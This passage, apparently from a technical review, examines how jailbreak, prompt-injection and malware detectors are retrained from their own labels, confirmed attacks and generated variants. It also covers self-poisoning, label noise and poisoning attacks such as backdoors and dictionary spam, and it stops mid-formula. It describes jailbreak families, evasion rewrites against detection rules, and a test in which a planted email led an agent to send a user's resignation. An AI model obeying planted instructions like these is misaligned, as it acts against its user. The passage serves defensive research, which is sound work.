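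On the main dataset, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the detection rate, which was 95.9%.) The monitor did worse than the self-trained detector on this dataset, but it caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert analysts rather than to label training data because of its higher false positive rate.

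### Malware detectors that poisoned themselves

An earlier Android malware detector, *DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019), also seemed to show that self-training could work for years. It uses a group of simple models that vote on each app. When one model starts to disagree with the group, the software retrains it to match the group's verdicts. After training on 6,286 apps from 2011, DroidEvolver had an F1 score of 95.27%, which fell by an average of only 1.06% a year over the next five years.

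Just over half of the apps in that dataset were malware, far more than in real use. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) recounts that when Kan and colleagues retested DroidEvolver in 2021 after correcting this and other biases, its performance suddenly collapsed. The cause was self-poisoning, in which a detector trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them, even if nobody plants bad samples.

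The base rate of malware matters because false alarms become training labels. If a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, about 5% of its malware labels are wrong when half of the apps are malware, but a third of those labels are wrong when only a tenth of the apps are malware.

*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by treating the two classes differently. Malware authors try to make their programs look benign, while ordinary developers have no reason to make theirs look malicious, so a low-confidence malware verdict is more likely to be right than a low-confidence benign one. MORPH randomly selects apps with a malware probability above 0.6 and adds an equal number of the apps that look most clearly benign. It also keeps the original human-labelled data, which makes up half of every training batch.

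Compared with the same neural network left unchanged, MORPH raised the average F1 score by 4.07% on Android apps and 0.83% on Windows files, and reduced the false negative rate by 14.78% and 5.74%, respectively. Some self-poisoning still appeared towards the end of the Android test. On that test, MORPH scored 53.8%, compared with 23.3% for DroidEvolver++, an improved version of DroidEvolver. Most of that gap comes from the choice of model, because the unchanged neural network already scored around 50%. More tellingly, DroidEvolver++ did slightly worse with its self-training updates than without them.

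ADAPT, from the same research group, adds three changes:

- **Moving thresholds.** Malware and benign labels have separate thresholds, which follow the detector's average confidence in each class. The new threshold is λμ + (1 − λ)τ, where τ is the base threshold, μ is the average confidence and λ sets how far the threshold moves. With τ = 0.70, μ = 0.60 and λ = 0.5, the malware threshold falls to 0.65.
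- **Altered copies.** The software makes extra training examples by swapping some of an app's features for those of other apps in the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current detector still gives it the original label.
- **Blended examples.** The software mixes pairs of items and their labels, which makes the detector less overconfident and the thresholds more useful.

Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT on five malware collections. These are the F1 scores for a detector built from decision trees:

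| Collection | Never retrained | ADAPT | Retrained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows files, 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows files, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT helped in every case, but where drift was severe, its gains were only about a third to a half of those true labels would have given. On the newer Android apps, it still missed 57% of malware. On the older ones, it cut the false negative rate from 42.7% to 22.2% but raised the false positive rate from 0.97% to 2.26%.

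Alam and colleagues also ran four other self-training methods. On the Windows and PDF files, none beat the decision-tree detector that was never retrained. One flagged 92% of benign files in the 2018 Windows collection.

ADAPT also depends on human labels for its tuning. Alam and colleagues chose its thresholds and other settings by trying up to 200 combinations on labelled data that was newer than the training data. They used separate labelled data to tune it for every collection except the 2018 Windows files, for which they reused settings from the 2020 files. An operator would need similar data to tune the system. Even with this tuning, the share of benign apps that ADAPT wrongly labelled as malware grew over time, especially after four years.

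In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) criticise the basic design of such methods. They argue that the detector that labels the new files has never trained on them, so it uses the information in them only to predict their labels.

### Whether errors fade or build up

The difference between the jailbreak and malware results comes down to how much of one version's error passes to the next. Kumar and colleagues proved an upper limit for a single round of self-training:

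new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + α* + a term that shrinks as the number of items grows

Here, ρ is the furthest that any item has to move to turn one round's data into the next, 1/R is the margin, and α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of the same type could reach on the new data. Loss counts misclassified items and those too close to the boundary, so it is at least as high as the error rate. The result assumes that ρ is smaller than the margin and that the share of harmful items stays constant, which real traffic often violates.

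If items move by a fifth of the margin, ρR is 0.2 and the old loss can grow by a factor of 2.5. Even if they hardly move, the factor is 2. A loss of 0.1% that doubled every round would pass 50% after nine rounds.

Kumar and colleagues showed that this worst case can happen by constructing data on which the loss doubles every second round until it reaches 50%. They also showed that one round can double the loss even without drift, so retraining a detector on its own labels when nothing has changed brings a risk and no benefit. But if each class forms a round cloud of points, the first detector is accurate enough, the drift is slow and unlabelled data is unlimited, self-training finds the best possible detector every time.

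Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much milder limit. After T rounds, with n unlabelled items in each,

final error ≤ initial error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + smaller terms

Δ is the average distance between one round's data and the next, and O hides constant factors. Each round adds to the error instead of multiplying it. The T/√n term is the error from learning from a limited sample in each round, so very frequent retraining on small batches can also increase the error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the error first fell and then rose as they increased the number of rounds.

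The milder limit doesn't prove that self-training helps, because by a lemma in the same paper, the error of a detector that is never retrained also grows by at most a constant times TΔ. Wang and colleagues' analysis also trains the new version on the old one's raw outputs and treats yes-or-no labels as a small modification. Kumar and colleagues found that the detector moves because the labels are yes-or-no, and their worst case uses such labels. So it would be unwise to rely on the milder limit for a loop that trains on yes-or-no labels.

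A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let e be the detector's error rate, a the share of that error that passes to the next version, and d the new error that drift adds each round:

e(next) = a × e + d

If a is below 1, the error settles at d / (1 − a). If a is above 1, it grows faster and faster. These are the error rates for a detector that starts with no errors and gains 0.1% from drift each week:

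| a | After 4 weeks | After 13 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.34% | 0.75% | 0.94% |
| 1.0 | 0.40% | 1.30% | 2.60% |
| 1.1 | 0.46% | 2.45% | 10.9% |

After four weeks, the safe loop and the runaway loop differ by less than 0.3 points. In a test with 1,000 harmful items, that is about two misses compared with five, a difference that could easily be chance. A short trial therefore can't establish that self-training is safe. In Piet and colleagues' main result, the detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over nine months of weekly updates, which suggests that *a* is well below 1. DroidEvolver's collapse suggests a value above 1. The value can also change, for example when the detector labels most instances of a new attack as benign.

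### Blocked items rarely get a true label

An operator could catch a runaway loop by comparing the detector's labels with the truth, but a detector that blocks items also determines which of them anyone can check later. This is called the selective-label problem. Banks have the same problem with loans because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

A chatbot's harmful answer is evidence that the guardrail missed a jailbreak, but a harmless question blocked by mistake leaves no answer to examine. The user may rephrase the question or leave. Piet and colleagues' monitor starts from the chatbot's answers, so it can't catch these mistaken blocks if it runs behind a blocking detector.

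If only items that pass the detector get true labels, every benign item with a true label is one the detector correctly let through. The measured false positive rate is then zero, whatever the real rate is. Meanwhile, the retraining loop stores wrongly blocked items as harmful examples and trains the next version on them, so that version is likely to block more items like them.

This is a particular problem for methods such as MORPH and ADAPT, which accept malware labels at fairly low confidence. In Alam and colleagues' tests on the older Android apps, ADAPT mislabelled a much larger share of benign apps than of malware. The researchers could see these errors because they had true labels for every app, but an operator who blocks apps labelled as malware would see very few of them.

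### Random audits and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of blocked items. The detector in the earlier example raises 1,100 alarms a day, of which 9% are real. Checking 100 random alarms would show that about 85% to 97% of the blocks were mistakes. This takes little work and measures the error that the loop can't otherwise detect.

People can often judge a blocked prompt by reading it. If they can't, the operator can run it on an isolated copy of the chatbot and check the answer without showing it to the user. A mail provider could deliver a small random share of suspected spam and see how recipients react, but it would be reckless to let through malware or requests for help with weapons in the same way.

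Random audits are much less useful for finding misses, because few of the items that pass are harmful. An operator can check suspicious items more often and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose people review one in 10 of the items that score just below the cut-off and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each miss they find then counts as 10 in the first group and 10,000 in the second. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but a single miss found in the second group can change it a lot.

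An audit also does little to fix the training data directly. If people correct a share c of the errors before each retraining, a in the formula becomes a × (1 − c). With a = 1.1, correcting 30% of errors lowers a to 0.77, and the error settles at about 0.43%. But an audit that labels a random 1% of items corrects only about 1% of the errors, which leaves a at 1.09, so the error keeps growing. To stop this, the operator has to use the audit's findings, for instance by relabelling every stored item that resembles a confirmed mistake.

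A second detector that relies on different evidence can find mistakes the first one misses. Of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector missed, 57% produced a harmful answer, and a separate monitor caught three quarters of those. Letting the monitor relabel everything the detector had passed, with no human check, raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9%. It also raised the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, or about 1,000 more false alarms per million benign prompts.

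Even a few human labels can improve a detector more than self-training does. On the two Android collections, Alam and colleagues retrained the decision-tree detector with 50 randomly chosen, correctly labelled apps a month, about 4% of new apps in the newer collection and 2% in the older one. The detector scored 62.5 and 79.2, compared with 57.1 and 73.2 for ADAPT with no new labels.

The comparison is rough because Alam and colleagues tuned the detectors separately for this experiment. When they picked the 50 apps by active learning, the score on the newer collection was 81.3, higher than the 68.3 reached with a full set of true labels in the main test. In this second experiment, adding ADAPT's self-labels to the 50 chosen apps raised the scores by only 0.4 and 0.7 points.

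## How does a loop turn a few new attacks into an updated detector?

An operator who finds a new kind of attack usually has only a few examples of it. A detector retrained on those alone may learn their exact wording and miss later attempts that are worded differently. Many loops therefore use variant generation, in which a language model writes a large number of training examples that resemble the observed attacks.

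### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues proposed this approach for AI safeguards in 2024, after attackers had publicly broken leading jailbreak defences within hours of release. A developer could watch for jailbreaks that work and quickly block similar ones, rather than try to stop every jailbreak in advance.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six families of jailbreak. In one, a language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. In the others, the attacker hides the request inside another task, asks the chatbot to relax its rules, fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying, builds up to the request over several turns, or writes it in code. They also made an altered version of each family, for instance by switching to a different code, to imitate attackers who adapt to a new defence.

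To generate variants, they showed a language model one observed jailbreak and had it summarise how the jailbreak worked, then write a similar one for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 variants per family and combined them with ordinary user prompts to update the defences in five ways. Two of these were the text-matching rules and the stored examples described earlier. The other three were:

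- retraining the detector, a language model with 8 billion parameters that screens each prompt
- training a much simpler classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
- having a language model write a passage that the system adds to every user's prompt to neutralise the attack.

Retraining the detector worked best. With just one example from each attack family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Of every 1,000 same-kind jailbreaks that used to work, about 4 still did, compared with about 64 of every 1,000 altered ones.

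Much of this improvement came from the variants. Without them, 12% of all test attacks succeeded against the retrained detector, and about 1.3% succeeded with 1,000 variants per family. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples in place of the missing variants to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from more varied examples rather than a larger number of them. The same variants only halved the attacks' success rate against the rules and the simple classifier. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less than writing more of them. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut successful attacks on the retrained detector by about 40%.

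The retrained detector also refused few additional harmless prompts, but the test made this result easier to achieve. Peng and colleagues set the detector's cut-off to keep the original refusal rate, and they took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from the same public collection.

The altered attacks came from the same six families that the detector had trained on, so the 15-fold figure doesn't measure how well the detector would handle a seventh family. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, but Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may find ways to exploit that response.

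### Which developers use rapid response

Anthropic, where some of the paper's authors work, has made rapid response part of its safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic can often fix a vulnerability within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

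Whether ten days is fast enough depends on the harm, because the first attacks always get through. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a fix could stop the help before they finish. It accepts that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little guidance. Peng and colleagues say that a developer shouldn't rely on rapid response alone when a single answer could do serious damage.

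Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of the slower kind of fix. Testers had found two broad types of attack that got past the company's classifiers. One split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the other had the chatbot disguise its answer. The old system judged questions and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was visible only in the two together. More training examples might have helped, but each classifier would still have seen only half of the exchange. Anthropic replaced the system with a classifier that reads both halves, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing but increased compute use by 50%. Further redesign reduced the added compute to about 1% of what it takes to run the model.

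Anthropic still treats its classifiers as unfinished. It tells users that those guarding Claude Fable 5 might change in response to feedback and experience.

OpenAI's Atlas browser includes an agent that can read pages and act on a user's behalf. To protect it, OpenAI runs a "rapid response loop" that targets prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to invent such attacks and try them on a simulated agent. In one test, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply.

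When this automated attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent to ignore the planted instructions. It also uses the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the agent. Peng and colleagues instead update a separate detector after someone has observed a jailbreak. Finding attacks internally can let OpenAI put a fix in place before there is a real victim, provided that the automated attacker generates the attacks that real attackers will try. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how much the update reduced successful attacks.

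### From a confirmed miss to 4,000 examples

Sangfor's loop, which Ming and colleagues call SESG, is the most fully documented case of variant generation in a commercial product. For each confirmed threat, staff write a description of what it includes and excludes. The gambling description covers coaching people to bet or cheat and encouraging them to gamble. It excludes research, regulation and warnings about gambling, even where these use the same words.

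The loop then generates examples in one of two ways. If the threat is a new disguise, a language model works out rewriting rules from the 30 or more examples staff supplied. Software applies those rules to plain requests from a store of over 50,000 harmful and over 50,000 benign ones, and each rewritten request keeps its original label. The stored requests cover ten categories of harm, so the guardrail learns to recognise the disguise on many kinds of request, including some that attackers haven't yet tried it on.

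If the threat is a new subject rather than a new disguise, language models imitate the examples and vary the details, for instance by moving from one casino game to another. In both cases, Sangfor uses three models from different companies, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses some of the requests. A typical batch has about 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign examples in Chinese, and the same number of each in English.

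Next, a language model checks every label against instructions drawn from the staff's description. It looks for academic or anti-gambling text mislabelled as harmful, and for betting advice presented as neutral analysis and mislabelled as benign. Failed examples go back for rewriting. Software also checks the whole batch, for example to make sure that a new disguise appears across all ten categories of harm. Ming and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels remain after these checks.

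### Benign examples close to the boundary

Half of each batch is benign, and the choice of benign examples matters as much as the choice of attacks. If every harmful example were about gambling and every benign one about cooking or travel, the guardrail could get a perfect training score by flagging any mention of gambling. It would then block a bank employee asking how to spot illegal money flows linked to gambling, or someone looking for help with a gambling addiction.

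For a new subject, Sangfor therefore generates all the benign examples close to the boundary. They share the topic and tone of the harmful ones and differ only in what they ask for or recommend. In one pair about gas leaks, the harmful text confidently tells readers to switch on an exhaust fan, which could ignite the gas, while the benign text tells them to open the windows and leave. The guardrail can't separate the two by topic, so it has to learn to separate them by their advice.

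The mix of training examples is different for a new disguise. Most of the benign examples are ordinary requests in the new form, and 20 to 30% are close to the boundary. This trains the guardrail not to treat the form itself as harmful. Sangfor's original guardrail, for example, flagged 67% of the benign role-play requests in the test set. After the role-play training round, the guardrail flagged 1.7%.

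Ming and colleagues didn't test the loop without near-boundary examples, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from them. Anthropic also lists such examples as a promising way to make its classifiers more accurate.

### Training on the guardrail's own mistakes

Before retraining, Sangfor's software runs the current guardrail on each example eight times to decide which ones to keep. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 80% or less. The software keeps every hard example and some of the easy ones.

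A guardrail that meets a new threat tends to make mostly one kind of error. On gambling, Sangfor's original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful requests, so most of the hard examples were harmful. Training on hard examples alone would push the new version towards flagging too much. To offset this, the software adds easy examples at a higher rate for the class, harmful or harmless, that the guardrail already handles well. It adds one easy example for every two hard ones in that class, and one for every four in the weaker class.

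In the gambling round, 2,080 of the 4,000 examples were hard. The published totals imply that about 1,520 of these were harmful and 560 benign. The software would then have added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy benign ones, bringing the total to 2,740.

Ming and colleagues compared this mix with three others on gambling and role-play, where the original guardrail erred in opposite directions:

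| Training examples from the new batch | Gambling: detection rate | Gambling: false positive rate | Role-play: detection rate | Role-play: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard, plus more easy ones from the weaker side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
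| Hard, plus more easy ones from the stronger side (Sangfor's mix) | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Dropping the easy examples reduced performance the most. Ming and colleagues report a loss of 8 to 9 F1 points for both threats, although the rates in the table imply a loss of only about 5 for role-play. Adding easy examples mainly to the wrong side raised false alarms on gambling from 6 to 32 out of 399 benign requests. On role-play, the same change lowered the detection rate by about 2 points.

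Sangfor's mix did about as well as the full batch. It had seven fewer misses and two fewer false alarms on gambling, but that difference could be chance. The main benefit of rebalancing is therefore a smaller training set. Because the data accumulates, each example left out saves work in every later round.

Some new versions need corrective training by reinforcement learning before release. The guardrail judges examples from all the threats so far and receives a reward for correct verdicts and a larger penalty for missing harm than for a false alarm. Two of the six documented rounds needed this training. It raised the F1 score on classical Chinese from 92.7 to 96.7 and on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4. In the role-play round, it also raised the score on every earlier threat.

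### What Sangfor's loop achieved

Each of the six documented rounds fixed the threat that started it. The largest gain was on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, where the F1 score rose from 21.56 with the original guardrail to 98.98 after that threat's round. The loop closed 14 of 15 threats in two months, with each round taking 16 to 24 hours.

The loop failed twice on the exception, the attack in a language with little training text, which then went to Sangfor's staff. More retraining wouldn't have fixed the poor training data, and the same problem could affect any subject that the writing models handle badly. The loop also takes only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from a jailbreak that builds up over several turns, as one of the six families in Peng and colleagues' test does.

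Sangfor ran the evaluation itself, using test sets drawn from its own traffic and labelled under its own policies, which favours Sangfor in the comparison with other companies' guardrails. For example, a guardrail not trained to flag claims about Chinese territory will score badly on them. Ming and colleagues have released the test sets for all six threats, so others can check those results, but the paper gives no scores for the other eight threats that the loop closed.

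They also repeated the six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. By the end, all three scored above 95 on each of the six threats, so the method doesn't depend on Sangfor's model.

### Loops that write rules

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that writes new detection rules instead of changing model parameters. The system protects AI agents against prompt injection by checking what their tools return from files, searches and web pages. It starts with 24 "skills", small folders that hold either a text-matching script or written instructions for a language model.

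When an attack gets through, a language model proposes up to three new skills. Software tests each one in isolation. To pass, a skill has to catch every example of the attack and flag no more than one of five benign texts. If none passes, the model receives the reasons they failed and tries again, for up to five rounds. A final filter removes skills that are too broad.

Few attempts produce a skill that the filter keeps. In the main experiment, 59 of 77 attempts produced no skill. The other 18 produced 24 skills, and the filter kept four of them. The language model generated about 2.18 million tokens (word fragments) in the process.

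Liang and colleagues tried the four new skills on 200 attacks against three agents. The success rate fell from between 77 and 80% to about 39%. The average hides a sharp split between the nine families of attack:

| Families | Success rate before the new skills | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Three families | 96–100% | 0–4% |
| Four families | 83–100% | 83–100% |
| Two families | 0% | 0% |

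Attacks from the last two families never succeeded, even against agents with no defence. The loop had access to half of the 200 attacks when it wrote the skills, but in the three families where the skills helped, almost no attack succeeded, including those that Liang and colleagues had held back. The skills therefore worked on new attacks from the same families, but they did almost nothing against the other four.

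Rules this narrow are easy to evade. Liang and colleagues let an automated attacker read the four skills and gave it five tries at rewriting each of 113 blocked attacks. It got 38 past the skills. For another 50, no rewrite could have worked, because the attacker had to keep a web address or similar target that the skills matched directly. Excluding those 50, it succeeded on 38 of 63 attacks, or 60%.

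One more update caught all 38 rewritten attacks. But it raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%, which means 16,000 more false alarms per million benign texts. If every round of evasion and repair added that many, the rules would soon flag too much ordinary traffic to be useful.

Rules still have practical advantages. Staff can read them, and CAITLYN's new skills run without calling a language model, so they add almost no computation to each check.

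### A loop driven by one accuracy score

Alboushy and colleagues' loop for Wazuh, an open-source security monitor, is much simpler. It retrains the detector on stored events that analysts have labelled whenever the detector's daily accuracy score on those events drops below 90%.

The training software creates artificial events for rare types of attack, without using a language model to write variants. It blends a real event with others similar to it until each rare type has 1,250 training events, and it cuts the most common type to the same number. This takes little compute and keeps common attacks from dominating the training data. But the blends stay close to known events, so they won't resemble a new attack method, whereas a language model's variants might.

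In their test, retraining on old and new events together gave an F1 score of 0.811 across all six types of attack, compared with 0.695 after retraining on the three new types alone.

The single trigger has two weaknesses. First, a high average can hide poor accuracy on one class. The detector sorts events into seven classes, normal traffic and six types of attack, and the score gives each class equal weight. If accuracy is 97% on six classes and 50% on the seventh, the average is 90.3%, which is too high to trigger retraining.

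The other weakness is that the software uses the same store for training and for the daily check. Just after an update, it scores the detector on events the detector has already trained on, so the result looks better than it would on new traffic. Keeping some labelled events out of training would give a more accurate score.

### Known families and new ones

The evidence for these loops is strongest when the next attack belongs to a family that the detector has already trained on. Sangfor tested its loop on published jailbreak methods that were not in the training data but used the same three disguises. Ming and colleagues report F1 scores of 94.0 for classical Chinese, 97.1 for role-play and 92.4 for mathematical symbols. These test sets contain no benign requests, so false alarms can't lower the scores. The scores mean that the retrained guardrail detected about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks,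 compared with 60%, 70% and 56% for the original.

Training on one family does much less for the next. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guardrail on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on. These are the F1 scores, in the order in which the loop handled the threats:

| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own round | Just after its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
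| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five earlier rounds on other threats raised the score on mathematical symbols by 11 points, and that threat's own round added another 28. Training that improves a guardrail on known threats can also make it worse at an unknown one. In the role-play round, corrective training improved the score on all five threats handled so far but lowered the score on mathematical symbols from 73.2 to 68.7.

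Liang and colleagues ran a similar test, giving their loop nine families of prompt injection one after another. For each family, they let it learn from some of the attacks it had missed and held back the rest. After all nine, it detected 30 of the 100 held-back attacks, up from 16 at the start, with no increase in false alarms. When they gave it the misses from all nine families at once, it produced no usable skill, because no single rule could cover such varied attacks.

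All 14 of the new detections came from two attack families that the loop had just written skills for. Ten of them were in one of the two families that had never succeeded against any agent, so most of the improvement was against attacks that did no harm in the main experiment.

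## How can poisoned or mislabelled samples damage the next version?

An update loop trains each new version on the labels it has collected, so a wrong label can cause wrong verdicts in the next version. Most wrong labels are accidental, but attackers often exploit the same weaknesses that cause these accidents.

### Malware labels that keep changing

Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus engines. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues measured how much these labels change. They chose 14,423 Windows files that users first uploaded on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan the files daily for the next 396 days and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

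The verdicts changed 2.57 million times. In about 68% of the changes, an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Two thirds of all changes coincided with an update to the engine. In another 15%, the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans, and Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Waiting did little to settle the individual verdicts. Only 9% of files kept the same verdict from every engine from day 50 until the end of the study. Combining the verdicts worked much better. Most researchers label a file as malware if at least a set number of engines flag it, and the choice of number matters a great deal:

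| Engines that must flag a file | Files whose label changed at least once in 396 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 engines kept the share below 10%. Yet of the 93 papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could identify, 50 counted a file as malware if even one engine flagged it.

These results qualify the estimate, cited by Pendlebury and colleagues, that combined verdicts take about a year to settle. With a sensible threshold, most files in this sample kept the same label from the first day to the last, although a stable label can still be wrong.

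Labels also change when VirusTotal adds or drops engines, as *Maat* (2020) points out. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) reports that, for two of the ten malicious apps in a small hand-labelled test set, VirusTotal had removed engines that correctly flagged the app. A file can therefore lose its malware label without any engine revising its verdict. *LAMDA* (2025), which tracks label changes in Android malware over several years, recommends refreshing old labels regularly.

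For the *EMBER2024* (2025) dataset, researchers queried VirusTotal again at least 90 days after the first query and used the newer verdicts. That delay is reasonable for a research dataset, but a loop that retrains every week would release about twelve versions in that time.

### Engines that share mistakes

Voting works best when the engines make their mistakes independently, but many don't. Zhu and colleagues found 16 engines that fell into five groups, with nearly identical verdicts within each group. In the largest group, six engines had almost the same history of verdicts on 98% of the files. If those six share a false alarm, the file will be labelled malicious at any threshold up to six.

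Some of these groups have a commercial explanation. ZoneAlarm, for example, uses Kaspersky's engine. Other engines seem to change their verdicts to match the majority. F-Secure often changed a verdict within a week of other engines making the same change. This is consistent with copying, but the companies may also have been responding to the same new evidence.

Malware family names have the same problem. *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that when several engines make the same error, tools that combine their family names can pass it on.

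Shared mistakes do more harm in training than scattered ones, because a detector can learn a rule from them. Zhu and colleagues created 80 harmless files with obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code to hide how it works. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. A detector trained on these verdicts could learn that obfuscated code is malicious, although legitimate developers also use obfuscation to protect their work.

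No voting threshold solved this. Zhu and colleagues mixed the 80 files with 120 obfuscated ransomware samples. To make 95% of the malware labels correct, they had to set the threshold between 45 and 55 engines, which missed about half of the ransomware. When they replaced the 80 files with ordinary harmless ones, thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well. All 200 obfuscated files were made from only four pieces of ransomware and two harmless programs, so the percentages may not hold for other software.

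### Careless reports from users

Mail filters that learn from the "report spam" button have a different source of error. Some people report newsletters they signed up for because that's quicker than unsubscribing.

Suppose a million legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages reach inboxes in a day. If people report half of the spam and 0.1% of the legitimate mail, the operator receives 500 correct reports and 1,000 wrong ones. If the filter then improves and lets through only 100 spam messages, the operator receives 50 correct reports and still 1,000 wrong ones. The share of reports that are wrong therefore grows as the filter improves, unless the operator checks them against something else.

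### What attackers want and what they control

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed an early taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For poisoning, the attacker's aim and degree of control matter most.

An attacker may want the detector to miss more harmful items. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguishes this aim, for spam, from attempts to cause false positives. False positives can help an attacker by blocking a competitor's messages or software, or by making the detector so annoying that its operator loosens the cut-off or turns it off.

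A detector with a backdoor from poisoned samples works normally on almost everything but passes harmful items that carry a feature chosen by the attacker. Ordinary test data won't contain that feature, so the detector's test scores may still look good.

The other important difference is how much control the attacker has over labels. Anyone can send an email or upload a file, but changing a label usually requires access to the labelling process or a way to mislead it.

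| Aim | The attacker controls only the samples | The attacker also influences the labels |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | Spam padded with words from ordinary mail | Harmless apps that antivirus engines mistake for malware |
| More misses | Harmless traffic that gradually shifts what counts as normal | Spam reported as "not spam" |
| Backdoor | Harmless programs that carry the chosen feature | Stored records altered to carry the feature and labelled benign |

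An attacker can sometimes corrupt training labels without having access to them. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Android malware detectors in which small changes to a harmless app cause antivirus engines to flag it. Developers who train on the engines' verdicts then add the wrong label to their training data. An attacker can therefore deliberately cause the kind of labelling error that also occurs by accident on VirusTotal.

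### A spam filter with correct labels and bad training data

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that judges messages by their words. They made it useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, summarised the attack as loading spam with huge dictionaries of words. People who trained the filter on these messages would correctly label them as spam, but the filter would also start to treat the ordinary words in them as signs of spam, causing false alarms on legitimate email.

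A simplified version of the score that such a filter gives each word is

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones, or 0.1% and 1%. Its score is the spam rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09, which makes it a strong sign of legitimate mail. Adding 100 spam messages that all contain the word, about 1% of the new total, raises its spam rate to 105 in 5,100, or 2.06%. Its score rises to 2.06 / 3.06, or about 0.67, which makes it a mild sign of spam. If thousands of other ordinary words change in the same way, most legitimate messages will look suspicious.

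Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a focused attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. This attack is harder to notice because most other mail can still arrive as usual.

In a 2004 report described by Virus Bulletin, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In one test, precision fell from 84% to 67%, so the share of flagged messages that were legitimate rose from 16% to 33%. In another, precision fell from 94% to 84%.

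Checking the labels would not have stopped either attack, since every poisoned message really was spam.

### Dragging the definition of normal

Some detectors flag activity that looks abnormal. If such a detector keeps updating its baseline for normal activity, an attacker may be able to shift that baseline a little at a time. A simple model shows how many samples this takes.

The detector represents each record of activity as a point. It stores n points, calculates their centre and flags any new point more than a distance r from that centre. It adds points within that radius to the store, so the centre can follow legitimate changes in behaviour. The attacker wants to move the centre by a distance d so that a planned attack falls within the radius.

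Suppose that each accepted point replaces a stored one chosen at random. Then

new centre = old centre + (new point − removed point) / n

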